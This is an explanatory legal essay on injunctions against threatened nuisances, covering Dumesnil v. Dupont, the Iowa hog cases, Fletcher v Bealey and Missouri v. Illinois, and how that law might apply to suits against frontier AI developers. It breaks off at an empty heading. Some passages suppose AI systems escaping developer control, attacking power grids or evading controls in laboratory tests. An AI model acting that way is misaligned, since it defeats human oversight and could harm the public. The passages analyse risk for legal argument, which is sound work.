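# Injunctions against threatened nuisances and large-scale harm from frontier AI

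## What an injunction against a threatened nuisance is

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something, and anyone who disobeys one faces penalties for contempt of court. Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries have long used injunctions against nuisances, which are unreasonable interferences with people's land or with rights that the whole public shares, such as smoke, stench and blocked roads. Usually the nuisance already exists when the plaintiff sues, but a court can also act earlier, for example before a factory opens, if the plaintiff shows that a nuisance is coming. American lawyers call this kind of nuisance anticipatory (or prospective or threatened). English lawyers call an order against it a *quia timet* injunction, from the Latin for "because he fears".

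In 2025 and 2026, plaintiffs asked American courts to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, to prevent future catastrophes. Judges developed the law of threatened nuisance in cases about gunpowder stores, landfills and hog farms, and a plaintiff who uses it against an AI company has to start from those rules.

### Private and public nuisance, and who may sue

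A private nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a person's use and enjoyment of land. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements set out American common law as a series of rules, defines it as a "nontrespassory invasion" (quoted in Open Casebook's *Nuisance*), which means that nobody has to enter the land. Noise and smells count. *A Dozen Landmark Nuisance Cases and Their Environmental Significance* begins with a 1611 dispute in which William Aldred complained that Thomas Benton's pigsty had made the air around his house unbreathable. Benton replied that Aldred "ought not to have such a delicate nose", but he lost. Under the Restatement, the harm must be significant to a normal person, not just to an unusually sensitive one. Only people with rights in the land can sue.

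A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the public, such as health or safety. It need not involve harm to anyone's land. *On Being a Nuisance* (Goldberg 2024) paraphrases a list by the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone: obstructing a public way, keeping a brothel, running a lottery, eavesdropping, and storing large quantities of explosives. These were crimes, but from about 1800 English authorities mostly stopped prosecuting them and sought injunctions in the civil courts instead. American officials began seeking injunctions at about the same time. Recently, cities and states have brought public nuisance suits over guns, lead paint and opioids. State high courts have tended to be sceptical, but some lower courts were receptive enough to help bring about settlements worth billions of dollars.

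Scholars disagree about how broad nuisance is. Some think public nuisance gives courts broad power over any widespread harm, especially when the other branches of government do nothing. Goldberg argues for a narrower view, that public and private nuisance are both wrongful interferences with other people's access to, or use of, physical spaces or resources. An AI system that knocked out a city's water supply would probably fit that definition, but one that flooded the public with falsehoods would fit it badly.

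Public officials, such as a state attorney general, can sue over a public nuisance on the public's behalf. A private plaintiff ordinarily has to show a special injury, which means harm different in kind from the public's and not just more of it. If someone dumps rubble across a road, a motorcyclist who hits it has a special injury, but a delayed commuter does not, even if she loses more time than any other driver. In *Modernizing Public Nuisance*, Antolini (2001) concludes that lawyers may have misread the 1535 case from which they derive this rule. The passage they rely on was a dissenting judge's hypothetical, and it arguably supported a test based on how much more the plaintiff suffered than others did. The stricter reading still prevailed. In 2018 the Arizona Supreme Court applied it against the Hopi Tribe, which had tried to stop a ski resort from making snow out of reclaimed wastewater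 on peaks sacred to the tribe. The court reasoned that everyone who visited the peaks would suffer the same environmental harm (cited in Blumm).

The Restatement's rule is looser for plaintiffs who seek an injunction but not damages. They may sue if they have standing as representatives of the public, in a citizen's action or in a class action, so they may not need a special injury. State rules vary. Goldberg contrasts California, which bars private plaintiffs from suing to enjoin a public nuisance unless they have a special injury, with North Carolina, where a county resident who posts a bond can sue over some kinds of nuisance. Connecticut allows only officials to sue over certain nuisances.

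These requirements are hardest to meet when the feared harm would fall on everyone alike. A private plaintiff who fears harm to all of humanity has, almost by definition, no injury different in kind from everyone else's. In federal court, the plaintiff must also establish standing, a personal stake that the court requires before it will hear the case. An attorney general who sues under state law on behalf of the state's public does not need to show a special injury.

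### Why a court can act before anyone is hurt

Damages compensate for a loss, so there is nothing to compensate before the loss occurs. In *Rutter v. Carroll's Foods of the Midwest* (1999), landowners who lived within about two miles of a new swine facility feared that its waste would ruin the aquifer beneath them. The federal District Court for the Northern District of Iowa let them seek an injunction but dismissed their claim for damages, which they could recover only if the threatened nuisance became an actual one.

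Injunctions govern future conduct. They come from equity, the body of law that grew up in the English Court of Chancery, whose judges ordered people to act or refrain from acting when money would not put things right. In a 1979 dispute between farmers' organisations, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that a plaintiff need not wait for an injury if there is a sufficient threat of irreparable injury.

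Before a nuisance exists, a court cannot award damages, so it can only stop the project or let it proceed. Once a nuisance exists, a court can let the business continue and make its owner pay the neighbours. The Iowa Supreme Court did roughly that in *Weinhold v. Wolff* (1996), where it found a hog operation to be a nuisance but refused to close it. *Not in My Neighborhood* (Teel, 2007), a study of how rural Iowans might keep large livestock operations away, considers the lack of a middle course an advantage for plaintiffs, because the judge cannot award money instead of stopping the project. It could just as easily hurt them, because the judge may demand a great deal of proof before stopping a project altogether.

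### Nuisance per se and nuisance in fact

A nuisance per se is an activity that is a nuisance wherever and however people carry it on. The usual examples are illegal businesses and extremely hazardous undertakings. Most nuisances are nuisances in fact (also "per accidens"), which means they become nuisances because of where or how people do them. The Iowa Supreme Court observed in 1950 that neither baseball nor a baseball park is a nuisance per se, but that people can run either so badly that it becomes a nuisance.

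A nuisance per se is easier to stop in advance because the plaintiff only has to show that the defendant is about to start. With a nuisance in fact, the plaintiff must also predict how the defendant will behave, and the defendant can promise to behave well. Iowa courts therefore usually deny an injunction when something "may or may not become" a nuisance, "depending on its use or other circumstances". They used those words in 1951 about a plan to bring more than 50 children to a school.

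Teel distinguishes where a facility is from how it is run, which leaves some room for injunctions within that rule. A judge may consider that a landfill will sit above a town's groundwater, or that a stockyard will open in a residential street, because no amount of care changes the location. But the judge cannot assume that the operator will skip the pollution controls, so the neighbours have to wait and see whether it does.

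### How likely the nuisance must be

American courts have no single standard for how likely a threatened nuisance must be before they will enjoin it. The strictest standard Teel identifies comes from Tennessee. Under *Wallace v. Andersonville Docks* (1972), the project must be a nuisance per se that is imminent and certain to occur, so a court could enjoin hardly any ordinary business.

In *Krueger v. AllEnergy Hixton, LLC* (2018), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals applied the rule that a nuisance must "necessarily result" to landowners who wanted to stop a mine for frac sand, which oil and gas drillers pump into wells to hold fractures open. Their complaint made three factual points: the mine would adjoin their homes or land, it would run around the clock, seven days a week, and frac sand mines were "known to" cause air and water pollution, noise, vibration and other ills. The majority held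 that this was not enough even to begin a lawsuit. Relying on *Wergin v. Voss* (1923), it required facts from which a court could conclude that the mine would "necessarily" or "certainly" create a nuisance and that harm to these plaintiffs was "inevitable and undoubted". The landowners had not described distances or topography, or tied a particular harm to a particular property, so at most they had shown "some unknown probability" of harm.

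The majority also argued that the high bar was reasonable, because a judge can see whether an existing nuisance does harm but has to guess about a planned one. The dissenting judge thought the majority had frozen this area of law for 95 years. In *Prah v. Maretti* (1982), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had let a homeowner sue over a neighbour's proposed house, which would have shaded the homeowner's solar collectors, without mentioning necessity or inevitability. The state's general test for a permanent injunction required only "a sufficient probability" of injury. The dissenting judge has a point about *Prah*, but nobody in that case disputed that the house would cast the shade, so the court had no reason to say how sure it needed to be. *Krueger* is still on the list of related cases in the state's civil jury instructions, which the Wisconsin State Law Library's *Nuisance* (2025) reproduces.

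Georgia's wording is a little softer. Under the Georgia Code (2006), a court may restrain a nuisance that someone is about to start if the damage will be irreparable and is "not merely possible but to a reasonable degree certain". Plaintiffs have had mixed results in the state. One trial judge halted construction of a 1,345-acre hog breeding facility, and the developers appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court in *Superior Farm Management v. Montgomery* (1999). Another trial judge refused to stop a family from building four poultry houses. The Georgia Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and held that the venture was a nuisance as a matter of law at that site, but the Georgia Supreme Court reversed the Court of Appeals in 2005. The Court of Appeals recounts these rulings in *Payne v. Terrell* (2006).

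In Illinois, a high probability of harm has sufficed. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical waste site, finding it "highly probable" that the site would cause substantial injury. A concurring judge favoured a sliding scale, under which the more serious the threatened harm, the less probable it has to be. Oklahoma's courts require even less. According to Teel, the Oklahoma Supreme Court approved an injunction against a landfill in *Sharp v. 251st Street Landfill* (1991) because a reasonable probability of groundwater contamination outweighed the landfill's usefulness.

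These phrases do not form an exact scale. Teel files *Wilsonville* under "necessarily result" because the Illinois judges also recited that formula before settling for high probability. The strict wording also blurs the difference between how sure a judge must be of a fact and how likely an event must be. In *Simpson v. Kollasch* (2008), the Iowa Supreme Court likened "necessarily result" to the standard of clear and convincing evidence, which lies between the ordinary civil standard and proof beyond reasonable doubt. But an engineer might prove beyond any doubt that a dam has a one-in-twenty chance of failing this year, and under the strict wording the plaintiff would still lose because the failure is improbable.

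### The Iowa hog cases

Iowa's disputes over hog confinement, in which companies raise thousands of hogs in closed buildings above their stored manure, show how the strict wording works at trial. In *Rutter*, the company argued that the neighbours had failed to plead that a nuisance would "clearly" or "necessarily" occur. The judge let the case proceed, saying the company had confused what plaintiffs must eventually prove with what they must plead at the outset. The Wisconsin majority in *Krueger* took nearly the opposite view 19 years later.

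The neighbours in *Simpson* reached trial and lost. A developer planned two identical pig facilities about two miles apart. The first would house 10,900 pigs and produce roughly five million gallons of manure a year, to be spread on nearby fields. The closest neighbours lived a mile away. Several had serious illnesses, and one, who took immunosuppressant drugs after a kidney transplant, feared infection. But the court measured the threat by its effect on a normal person, and the neighbours' own physician conceded under cross-examination that ill effects would not "necessarily result".

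The evidence about water was stronger. The water table was three to six feet below the surface, and the manure pit would be ten or eleven feet deep. A former water plant operator rated the potential for contamination "high to moderate". The developer's engineer pointed to reinforced concrete, raised ground and drainage tiles as safeguards, and the court held that the neighbours had not proved that contamination would necessarily follow. An Oklahoma judge might well have decided the other way on the same testimony, after weighing a reasonable probability of groundwater contamination against the usefulness of another hog farm.

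The experts for both sides agreed that the smell would depend much on the wind, the trees and the skill of whoever spread the manure. That made the nuisance "debatable", which was not enough for an injunction. The developer also relied on its compliance with state environmental standards. Compliance is no defence to a nuisance claim in Iowa, but the court accepted it as some evidence that a nuisance would not necessarily arise.

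The court declined to consider the second facility because its permit had expired and the developer had no current plans to build it.

The neighbours could still sue once the pigs arrived, as Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation notes in its account of the case. That consolation has since lost some of its value. In 2004 the Iowa Supreme Court had held unconstitutional a statute that severely limits nuisance damages against such operations. In *Garrison v. New Fashion Pork* (2022), which Hines (2026) discusses, the same court overturned that ruling. Telling people to wait and then sue is a better answer where the later suit can succeed. (Elsewhere the early suit sometimes does: Teel cites an Illinois appeal court that in 2003 found sufficient evidence that a hog facility was substantially certain to damage health and property values.)

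### Probability, imminence, gravity and irreparability

These decisions involve four separate questions that judges often treat as one: how likely the harm is (probability), how soon it would come (imminence), how bad it would be (gravity), and whether money or later repairs could undo it (irreparability).

The two facilities in *Simpson* show that probability and imminence are distinct. Construction of one was plainly near, but its neighbours failed to show that harm was probable enough. The other might have smelled just as bad, but nobody was about to build it. Gravity and irreparability are also distinct. A large fall in the price of a house is grave for its owner, but money can compensate for it in a way that it can't for a polluted aquifer. The Tennessee formula combines imminence with certainty, and the Georgia statute combines certainty with irreparable damage. Combining them does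 little harm in disputes over hogs and sand, where all four factors usually favour the same result.

A catastrophe from AI would be as grave and irreparable as any harm a court has considered, but its probability and date are in dispute. Teel reads the Oklahoma approach as requiring no proof of likelihood when the harm is grave enough. That reading goes too far, because the Oklahoma court found a reasonable probability of harm before it balanced anything.

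### Preliminary and permanent injunctions

A judge grants a permanent injunction after trial, having heard all the evidence. A preliminary injunction, which Georgia's courts call interlocutory and Florida's call temporary, lasts until the trial ends. It exists because a trial can take years, and a mine that the plaintiff sued to stop may be operating by the end. It is riskier to grant than a permanent one because the judge decides on a partial record. Federal courts normally require the plaintiff to post security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong.

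Federal judges decide whether to grant one by a four-factor test, which the US Supreme Court restated in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales. The plaintiff must show:

- a likelihood of winning the case at trial;
- a likelihood of irreparable harm before then without the order;
- a balance of hardships in the plaintiff's favour, after comparing what the order would cost the defendant with what refusing it would cost the plaintiff;
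- that the order would serve the public interest.

The Supreme Court rejected a more lenient test under which a possibility of irreparable harm was enough. Many state courts use similar tests. For a permanent injunction, the plaintiff must have won the case. Under the federal test, from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), courts then consider whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether damages would be inadequate, where the balance of hardships lies, and whether the order would harm the public interest.

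In a threatened nuisance case, the probability standard is part of the first factor. To get a preliminary injunction in a "necessarily result" state, a plaintiff must persuade the judge, on early evidence, that a later trial will probably show the harm is almost certain. The remaining factors can still defeat the claim, and they weigh more heavily against the plaintiff as the defendant's business grows and more people rely on it.

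In a frontier AI case, that business would be training and deploying a model. To train one, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network on many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. To deploy it, the developer makes it available to the public, other companies or its own staff, increasingly as an agent that writes code and operates computers with little supervision.

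## Gunpowder stores near homes: Dumesnil v. Dupont (1858)

Nineteenth-century merchants kept gunpowder in buildings called magazines or powder houses. Most never exploded, but one that did could wreck houses hundreds of yards away. Neighbours who sued to remove a magazine asked judges to act on a danger that was unlikely but deadly, as opponents of frontier AI do now.

### The powder house outside Louisville

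The Kentucky Court of Appeals decided *Dumesnil v. Dupont* in February 1858. Dumesnil wanted the courts to remove a powder house on the Oakland plank road, within half a mile of Louisville's city limits and about 330 yards from his home. A tavern was about 260 yards from the powder house, and two other homes were 300 and 500 yards from it. Dumesnil alleged that the owners kept large quantities of powder there with nobody in charge, and that an explosion would kill or badly injure his family and neighbours.

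The owners were merchants who supplied all the powder sold in Louisville. They had bought the building in July 1854, a year after its construction, and said they had not known of any objection to it. They described its fence, its lightning rods and the "trusty man" who watched it constantly and was the only person who could go in. They said that they kept only enough powder to meet demand and that the trade was useful to the city. They also said that an explosion was "very remote and improbable" and would not seriously hurt the neighbours. The evidence supported most of this, although witnesses disagreed about what an explosion would do. Dumesnil did not try to prove any fault in the building or its management.

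Dumesnil lost at trial and on appeal. Judge Duvall, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, followed Lord Brougham, an English judge, in refusing to stop something that only might become a nuisance. Conflicting evidence or doubtful injury was also enough reason to refuse. So Dumesnil had to show that a powder house was a nuisance per se.

Duvall decided that it was not, mainly because magazines had a good safety record. Army forts on the western frontier generally kept their magazines 30 to 100 feet from the troops' quarters, and according to the testimony none had exploded. A witness with more than 20 years in the powder business had heard of only two explosions, at Maysville and Nashville. Duvall admitted that he did not know how many powder houses Americans had built in the previous fifty years, how many had exploded or how much damage they had done. He still suggested that a calculation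 by "the doctrine of chances" would show the danger to be "more imaginary than real".

That calculation contains no numbers, and the two explosions the witness remembered were bad ones. At Nashville in 1847, lightning struck a magazine that reportedly held over 500 kegs. The Nashville Historical Newsletter's *The Powder Magazine Explosion (1847)* reports three deaths and more than fifty houses destroyed or left unfit to live in. At Maysville, in Duvall's state, unknown people set fire to 800 kegs in August 1854, a month after the Louisville merchants bought their magazine. According to a local newspaper report reprinted in *August 13, 1854* (2008), every house in the town was damaged and a 43-pound stone landed a mile and a third away.

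Careful management mattered a great deal to Duvall. He saw no evidence that a well-built, well-guarded powder house was more dangerous than a locomotive in a crowded street or a steam-powered factory among homes, and he knew of no court that had held either of those to be a nuisance. If fear of an explosion were enough, he thought, judges would have to take charge of every railway and steam engine in the country. He left open what he would have done about a badly kept powder house.

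### People v. Sands and the argument from care

Duvall relied heavily on *People v. Sands* (1806), a criminal prosecution in New York. The indictment charged the defendants with keeping fifty barrels of gunpowder near houses and a public street in Brooklyn. The jury convicted, but the state's Supreme Court set the conviction aside by three votes to one.

Justice Livingston, one of the three, had presided over two trials about the same powder house. The first jury acquitted because an explosion seemed unlikely. Only one witness had ever heard of a magazine exploding, and that witness knew of only one case. At the second trial, the magistrates sitting with Livingston insisted that any powder house so close to homes was a nuisance in law, so the jury never considered how dangerous this one was. Livingston thought owners could store powder where they liked as long as they did not expose people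 to "probable danger". If "mere possible injury" were a crime, he wrote, nobody could keep more than a tiny amount of powder.

He also argued that if the law drove magazines far from towns, nobody would pay to build them, and people would keep their powder in less safe places. A fire in Syracuse, New York, supports his argument. In August 1841 a carpenter's shop caught fire with 27 kegs of powder secretly stored inside. Volunteer firemen and hundreds of spectators were standing around it when the powder exploded, killing 25 people at once and injuring 60, according to *Gunpowder Explosion on Oswego Canal Kills 25, Injures 60* (2016). The explosion at the Nashville magazine killed three people, although the magazine held nearly twenty times as many kegs.

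Justice Spencer dissented. Careful people have accidents too, he said, and lightning might strike the building, so only the place and the quantity mattered.

Duvall read *Sands* too broadly. The majority held only that the indictment was defective because it did not allege carelessness or anything else that made this particular store dangerous. New York's highest court read it that way in *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), where a fireworks maker's magazine had exploded for no apparent reason despite the usual safeguards. The trial judge had told the jury to find for the fireworks maker unless he had been careless. The higher court ordered a new trial because whether a magazine is a private nuisance depends on the location, the quantity and the surroundings as well as the care taken.

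### Danger as a present nuisance

Tennessee's Supreme Court had already gone further in *Cheatham v. Shearon* (1851), a suit for damages by a man who lost five houses when a powder magazine in Nashville exploded. Five or six hundred people lived within 500 yards of the magazine. Justice Green held that a large store of powder in a populous part of a city is a nuisance per se, because he believed that no human precaution could guard against lightning. He conceded that if only people could set off the powder, there would be a strong argument that whether a store is a nuisance depends on how it is kept.

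Duvall refused to follow *Cheatham*, objecting that it was a suit for damages after an explosion. That distinction is fair, although *Sands* was not an injunction case either. He also objected that *Cheatham* turned any fear into a nuisance, however remote the danger. Green had said nearly the opposite, that "idle and silly fears" do not count and that the danger has to be real.

In *Wier's Appeal* (1873), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court voted three to two for an injunction against a gunpowder magazine that had never exploded. Arthur Kirk had chosen a ravine near Sharpsburg, a growing suburb of Pittsburgh, despite the neighbours' objections. One plaintiff lived 510 feet away, and a busy turnpike passed 115 feet from the building. Kirk's witnesses, some of them experienced military men, admitted some danger but called it very slight. Justice Sharswood focused on what an explosion would do,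 without finding that they were wrong about the odds. He drew on testimony from a man who lived seven-eighths of a mile from the Maysville magazine, where an eighty-pound rock had landed within eighteen inches of where he lay. The ravine at Sharpsburg opened towards the road like "a huge mortar", and Sharswood thought it futile to calculate where the stones would go.

The fullest argument that danger is itself a nuisance is in the Missouri case *State ex rel. Hopkins v. Excelsior Powder Manufacturing Co.* (1914). The state's attorney general sued to stop a powder factory south of Kansas City. In November 1908, one of its buildings, with 20,000 pounds of powder inside, had exploded as a passenger train went by. Flying glass cut the passengers, machinery landed more than a quarter of a mile away, and a shop window broke four miles away. The company cited *Dumesnil* and said that another explosion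 was a mere possibility.

Commissioner Roy, whose opinion the Missouri Supreme Court adopted, answered that a magazine does damage both by exploding, which happens at irregular intervals, and by constantly endangering everyone within range. The constant danger is a nuisance even if the magazine never explodes. The magazine had already nearly stopped land sales nearby, except in one village. He put the fall in land values at $160,000 or more, compared with a loss of about $90,000 to the company if it had to close the plant.

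Roy counted ten states and a federal court that did not require proof of negligence in explosives cases, and three states (Kentucky, Alabama and California) that did. His count overstates the support for injunctions because it includes damages suits such as *Heeg*, brought after the powder had exploded. He said that danger alone was enough, but he had an actual explosion to prove the danger. *Wier's Appeal* is the better precedent for someone who wants to prevent a first disaster.

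### What decided these cases

Both the size and the speed of the possible explosion mattered. Sharswood repeated a distinction from an earlier Pennsylvania case: people near a burning building can usually escape, but people near an explosion cannot. In that earlier case, the court had refused to stop the owners of a steam planing mill from rebuilding it after a fire. In *People's Gas Co. v. Tyner* (1892), Indiana's Supreme Court added that money cannot make up for a death. It upheld a temporary injunction against a company that had brought roughly 340 pounds of nitroglycerin into the middle of a small city to blast open a gas well. The plaintiff's house was some 200 feet away.

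Judges also considered how many people were within range, but they looked at more than the number of homes nearby. In *Dilworth's Appeal* (1879), the Pennsylvania court refused to remove another magazine near Pittsburgh, even though about as many families lived close to it as to Kirk's. The nearest built-up district was two miles away behind hills, nobody was likely to build nearby for some years, and the ravine pointed away from the road. The road was 22 feet from the magazine, but only about three farmers used it. The lower court had thought *Wier's Appeal* required it to grant the injunction.

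*Dilworth* also shows that it mattered a great deal whether the powder could be stored somewhere safer. Pittsburgh's industries needed it, and the judges doubted that the county had a better site. In *Wier's Appeal*, by contrast, the order barred Kirk from storing powder at that spot or in its vicinity but left him free to store it elsewhere. The Missouri court directed the trial court to relax the order if the company could show that keeping smaller amounts, far enough apart, would not endanger anyone outside its land. The Indiana judges told the gas company to make do with whatever gas flowed without blasting. None of these injunctions banned explosives altogether.

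The sharpest disagreement was over whether care could remove the danger. Duvall thought good management made an explosion too unlikely to worry about, while Green thought no amount of care could stop lightning. In Missouri, one of the company's own experts settled the question by testifying that he knew of no way to run a powder mill without the hazard of explosion.

### How far the comparison with frontier AI holds

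A plaintiff suing over AI can allege a larger and deadlier harm than any powder magazine could cause, but how fast that harm would come depends on the scenario. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and attacked power grids within hours would leave no more time to react than an explosion would. If the damage built up over months, a judge could reasonably ask why the plaintiff should not return to court when it began.

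Judges in the powder cases knew from experience what gunpowder does when it ignites, and argued over how often that would happen and who would be close enough to be hurt. A plaintiff suing over frontier AI has no such history to rely on, so the parties would also dispute whether the catastrophe can happen at all. Under Duvall's approach, that dispute alone would probably defeat the claim. But Duvall's argument from the forts' safety record would not help a developer much. The forts had stored the same substance year after year, whereas each generation of AI models can do things that earlier ones could not, so years without a catastrophe are weaker evidence that the next model is safe.

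Smaller incidents might partly fill the gap. The Missouri factory had seven explosions before the one in 1908, none of which did substantial damage outside its grounds. They involved smaller amounts of the same material, and an expert could explain how the force of an explosion grows with the amount of powder. An AI plaintiff who relied on minor losses of control would similarly need to explain how the same failure in a more capable model could kill people.

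Moving the danger out of town has no close equivalent for frontier AI. People can use a model over the internet from anywhere, and anyone who obtains a copy can run it elsewhere, so the location of the developer's data centre matters little. An order to stop developing frontier models would therefore be much more like the total ban Livingston warned of than the order against Kirk. Livingston's other argument applies too, since work halted at one company might continue at a less careful one, perhaps in a country where the court has no power. A request that the developer keep a model in isolation, or release a less capable version, would be closer to what the Missouri court allowed.

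A developer's safety measures would correspond to the fence and the watchman, and the plaintiff would want the developer's own experts to admit, as the powder expert did, that these measures do not remove the hazard. Roy quoted an English decision of 1857 about stored naphtha, a flammable liquid, under which it was enough that the danger would alarm people "of steady nerves and reasonable courage". Fear of AI is harder to dismiss as imaginary because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the signatories did not say that any particular model was dangerous, or that no amount of care could make it safe.

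The argument that danger is a present nuisance fits AI imperfectly. Roy could point to farms that had lost half their value because of their location. A frontier model threatens people wherever they live, so its danger does not lower the price of nearby homes.

Timing may help the plaintiff more. Sharswood said the case for removing a long-established business must be much clearer than for stopping a newcomer whose neighbours object at the outset. A model that a company has not yet trained resembles Kirk's new magazine, while one that millions of people already use resembles a long-established business. The company would reply that it has been training models for years and that the next one is part of the same business.

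## River pollution that had not yet happened: Fletcher v Bealey (1885) and Missouri v. Illinois (1906)

An explosion gives no warning, so the neighbours of a powder magazine could not wait for one before suing. Pollution usually spreads more slowly, so a judge can tell a worried plaintiff to come back when it starts. Judges did so in two well-known river cases. In Fletcher v Bealey (1885), an English paper maker sued over a leak that had not begun, and lost. In Missouri v. Illinois (1906), the state of Missouri sued over Chicago's sewage and lost after six years because it could not prove that the sewage was making anyone ill.

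### The paper maker and the heap of waste

Fletcher needed clean river water to make paper. The defendants were dumping vat waste, a residue from alkali works, on land upstream. Fletcher feared that liquid from the heap would reach the river and asked the court to stop the dumping.

Mr Justice Pearson decided *Fletcher v Bealey* in January 1885. He began with an earlier remark by Lord Justice Mellish that a court would act at once if a plaintiff proved that he was certainly about to suffer very substantial damage. Pearson then held that the plaintiff in a *quia timet* action must prove both "imminent danger" and that the damage, if it comes, will be "very substantial". He almost added that the damage must be irreparable. Unless the danger was so near that delay would undoubtedly bring the damage, he thought the plaintiff had to show that he would be unable to protect himself when it came.

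Fletcher failed because the defendants could quite possibly keep the liquid out of the river by taking care, and because somebody might discover a way to make it harmless before any began to flow. Uniper's *Claimant's Authorities Bundle for Hearing on 30 July 2025* (2025), a collection of judgments that the energy company assembled for its own lawsuit, includes the law reporter's summary of these reasons.

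So Pearson weighed a possible discovery in the defendants' favour, though nobody had made it yet. That was reasonable on the facts, because the paper maker lost little by waiting. An AI developer could similarly argue that safety research will catch up before its models become dangerous, but the argument works only if that is likely. The waste in the heap did not become more poisonous as chemistry advanced, whereas AI developers are making their models more capable while they look for ways to make them safe.

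Pearson dismissed the action with costs, so Fletcher had to pay the other side's legal bills. He expressly left Fletcher free to sue again if the waste did him actual injury or the danger became imminent. In *Hooper v Rogers*, nearly ninety years later, one barrister explained that Fletcher lost because he would have had enough warning to return to court in time. The opposing barrister gave the example of a plaintiff whose house stands next to a factory chimney that is about to fall, who would not have enough warning because the chimney would come down in seconds.

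### Chicago's canal and the ruling of 1901

In the 1890s Chicago's sewage drained into Lake Michigan. To divert it, the Sanitary District of Chicago, a public body, cut a canal through the low ridge west of the city and reversed the flow of the Chicago River. The sewage would then flow down the Des Plaines and Illinois rivers and enter the Mississippi about 43 miles above St. Louis, which took its drinking water from the Mississippi.

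Missouri sued Illinois and the Sanitary District in January 1900, directly in the US Supreme Court, which hears disputes between states. In the complaint, reproduced in *Missouri v. Illinois & the Sanitary District* (1901), Missouri alleged that more than one and a half million people, along with stockyards, slaughterhouses and distilleries, would send about 1,500 tons of filth a day towards the Mississippi, and that the river would "of a certainty" become unfit to drink. Missouri asked for a permanent injunction and a temporary one while the case went on. The canal opened on 17 January 1900 and was still carrying sewage when the case ended.

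The defendants demurred, arguing that the suit should fail even if every fact in the complaint was true. Today they would file a motion to dismiss. Most of the objections concerned the Court's power to hear the case. Illinois said that Missouri had no injury of its own and was lending its name to a few riverside towns. The Court disagreed in January 1901 and ordered the defendants to answer the complaint. The vote was 6–3, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri v. Illinois and the Sanitary District of Chicago (1901)*.

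That ruling settled very little about what Missouri would have to prove. Five years later, in *Missouri v. Illinois*, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1906) said the Court had indicated only in general terms that the evidence must be definite, the nuisance must not be doubtful, and the danger must be "real and immediate".

### Typhoid, barrels of bacteria and rival experts

By 1906 Missouri had amended its complaint to say that the canal was already causing all the harm it had feared. But nobody could see or smell the harm. The canal mixed the sewage with so much lake water that the Illinois River, once sluggish and foul, had become fairly clear, and edible fish had come back. Holmes thought the suit would almost certainly have failed fifty years earlier, before scientists understood how typhoid spreads. Missouri had to show that typhoid had increased in St. Louis, that nothing but the sewage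 explained the increase, and that the typhoid bacillus could survive the 357-mile journey.

St. Louis recorded between 95 and 131 typhoid deaths a year from 1895 to 1899, then 154, 181, 216 and 281 in the four years after the canal opened. The yearly average was 85 per cent higher than in the previous five years, but only 23 per cent higher than in the whole decade from 1890 to 1899. Typhoid had also killed many people in the early 1890s, including 441 in 1892. Holmes did not work out these averages, but he thought the figures alone gave very little ground for blaming Chicago.

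The defendants said that part of the rise came from a change in record-keeping, because the typhoid count now included fevers that officials used to list as miscellaneous. Holmes assumed in Missouri's favour that the rise was real. Missouri then argued that Chicago must be the cause, since typhoid had not increased in the same way along the Missouri River or the upper Mississippi. The defendants had a good answer, which was that typhoid had not increased along the Illinois River either, although the towns there were closer to Chicago's sewage than St. Louis was. Typhoid in St. Louis also did not rise and fall with typhoid in Chicago.

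Missouri's most ambitious evidence was an experiment with a tracer bacterium, used because nobody expected to find the typhoid bacillus in so much water. The tracer, *Bacillus prodigiosus*, was almost unknown in those rivers and lived about as long as typhoid or slightly longer. On 6 November Missouri's scientists emptied 107 barrels of it into the canal, with a reported billion bacteria in each cubic centimetre. They found one bacterium at the St. Louis water intake tower on 4 December and four more over the next three days, two at the tower and two at the mouth of the Illinois.

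Missouri said this proved that typhoid could make the journey. The defendants said that finding so few of the bacteria in so many samples proved that practically no typhoid would. Each side had a point, because the experiment showed that the journey was possible, but not how often typhoid would survive it or whether enough would arrive to infect anyone. Similarly, a laboratory test in which an AI model evades its controls shows that evasion is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use.

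The experts also disagreed about how long the water took to reach St. Louis and how long typhoid could survive in it. Floats suggested that the water took between 8 and 18½ days to reach the city, and another two days to get from the intake to people's taps. The defendants thought the bacteria took much longer. Missouri's experts believed typhoid might stay dangerous for 25 days or more. The defendants' experts hung typhoid germs in the Illinois River in permeable sacs and concluded that they died within three or four days. Missouri objected that the germs might have been weak, or might have escaped from the sacs. Holmes thought it was enough that the experiment raised "at least a serious doubt". Missouri had the burden of proof, so it lost on every point where the science was evenly balanced.

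### Holmes's standard of proof

The Court rejected the claim unanimously. Holmes wrote that it would intervene only if a case was "of serious magnitude, clearly and fully proved" and rested on a principle that the Court was willing to maintain against all opposing arguments.

Holmes set the bar so high because the defendant was a state acting under its own statute, and a ruling about what one state owed another would be very hard for anyone but the Court to undo. He said that facts good enough for an injunction between private citizens might not be good enough here. A lawyer for an AI company who quoted his standard would be stretching it, because the company is not a state and a legislature could change the rule afterwards if it disliked the outcome. Holmes's treatment of the evidence is harder for a plaintiff to get around. He also found that the experts flatly contradicted each other on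 the central fact, and a plaintiff with the burden of proof can lose on that ground under any standard.

Missouri weakened its case by letting its own cities put sewage into the same rivers, in some cases upstream of the St. Louis intake. Holmes said this entitled Illinois to demand the strictest proof that Missouri had not caused the typhoid itself. He added that St. Louis plainly needed to filter its water or protect it in some other way, whatever Chicago did, and that the same precautions would work against both Chicago's sewage and Missouri's own. He also warned Missouri that if it won, states further down the Mississippi might sue it next.

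An AI developer could borrow much of Holmes's reasoning to argue that its competitors are building similar models, so stopping one company would remove only part of the danger, and that banks and power companies have to strengthen their defences anyway. If a state sued while its own agencies used the company's models, the developer would raise that in court. But when many people contribute to a danger, Holmes's reasoning lets each point to the others, and nobody has to stop. It is also less convincing where one company is clearly ahead, because its next model may have capabilities that no other model has.

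Holmes dismissed the case without prejudice, as Pearson had done, which left Missouri free to try again with better evidence.

### Getting past a motion to dismiss

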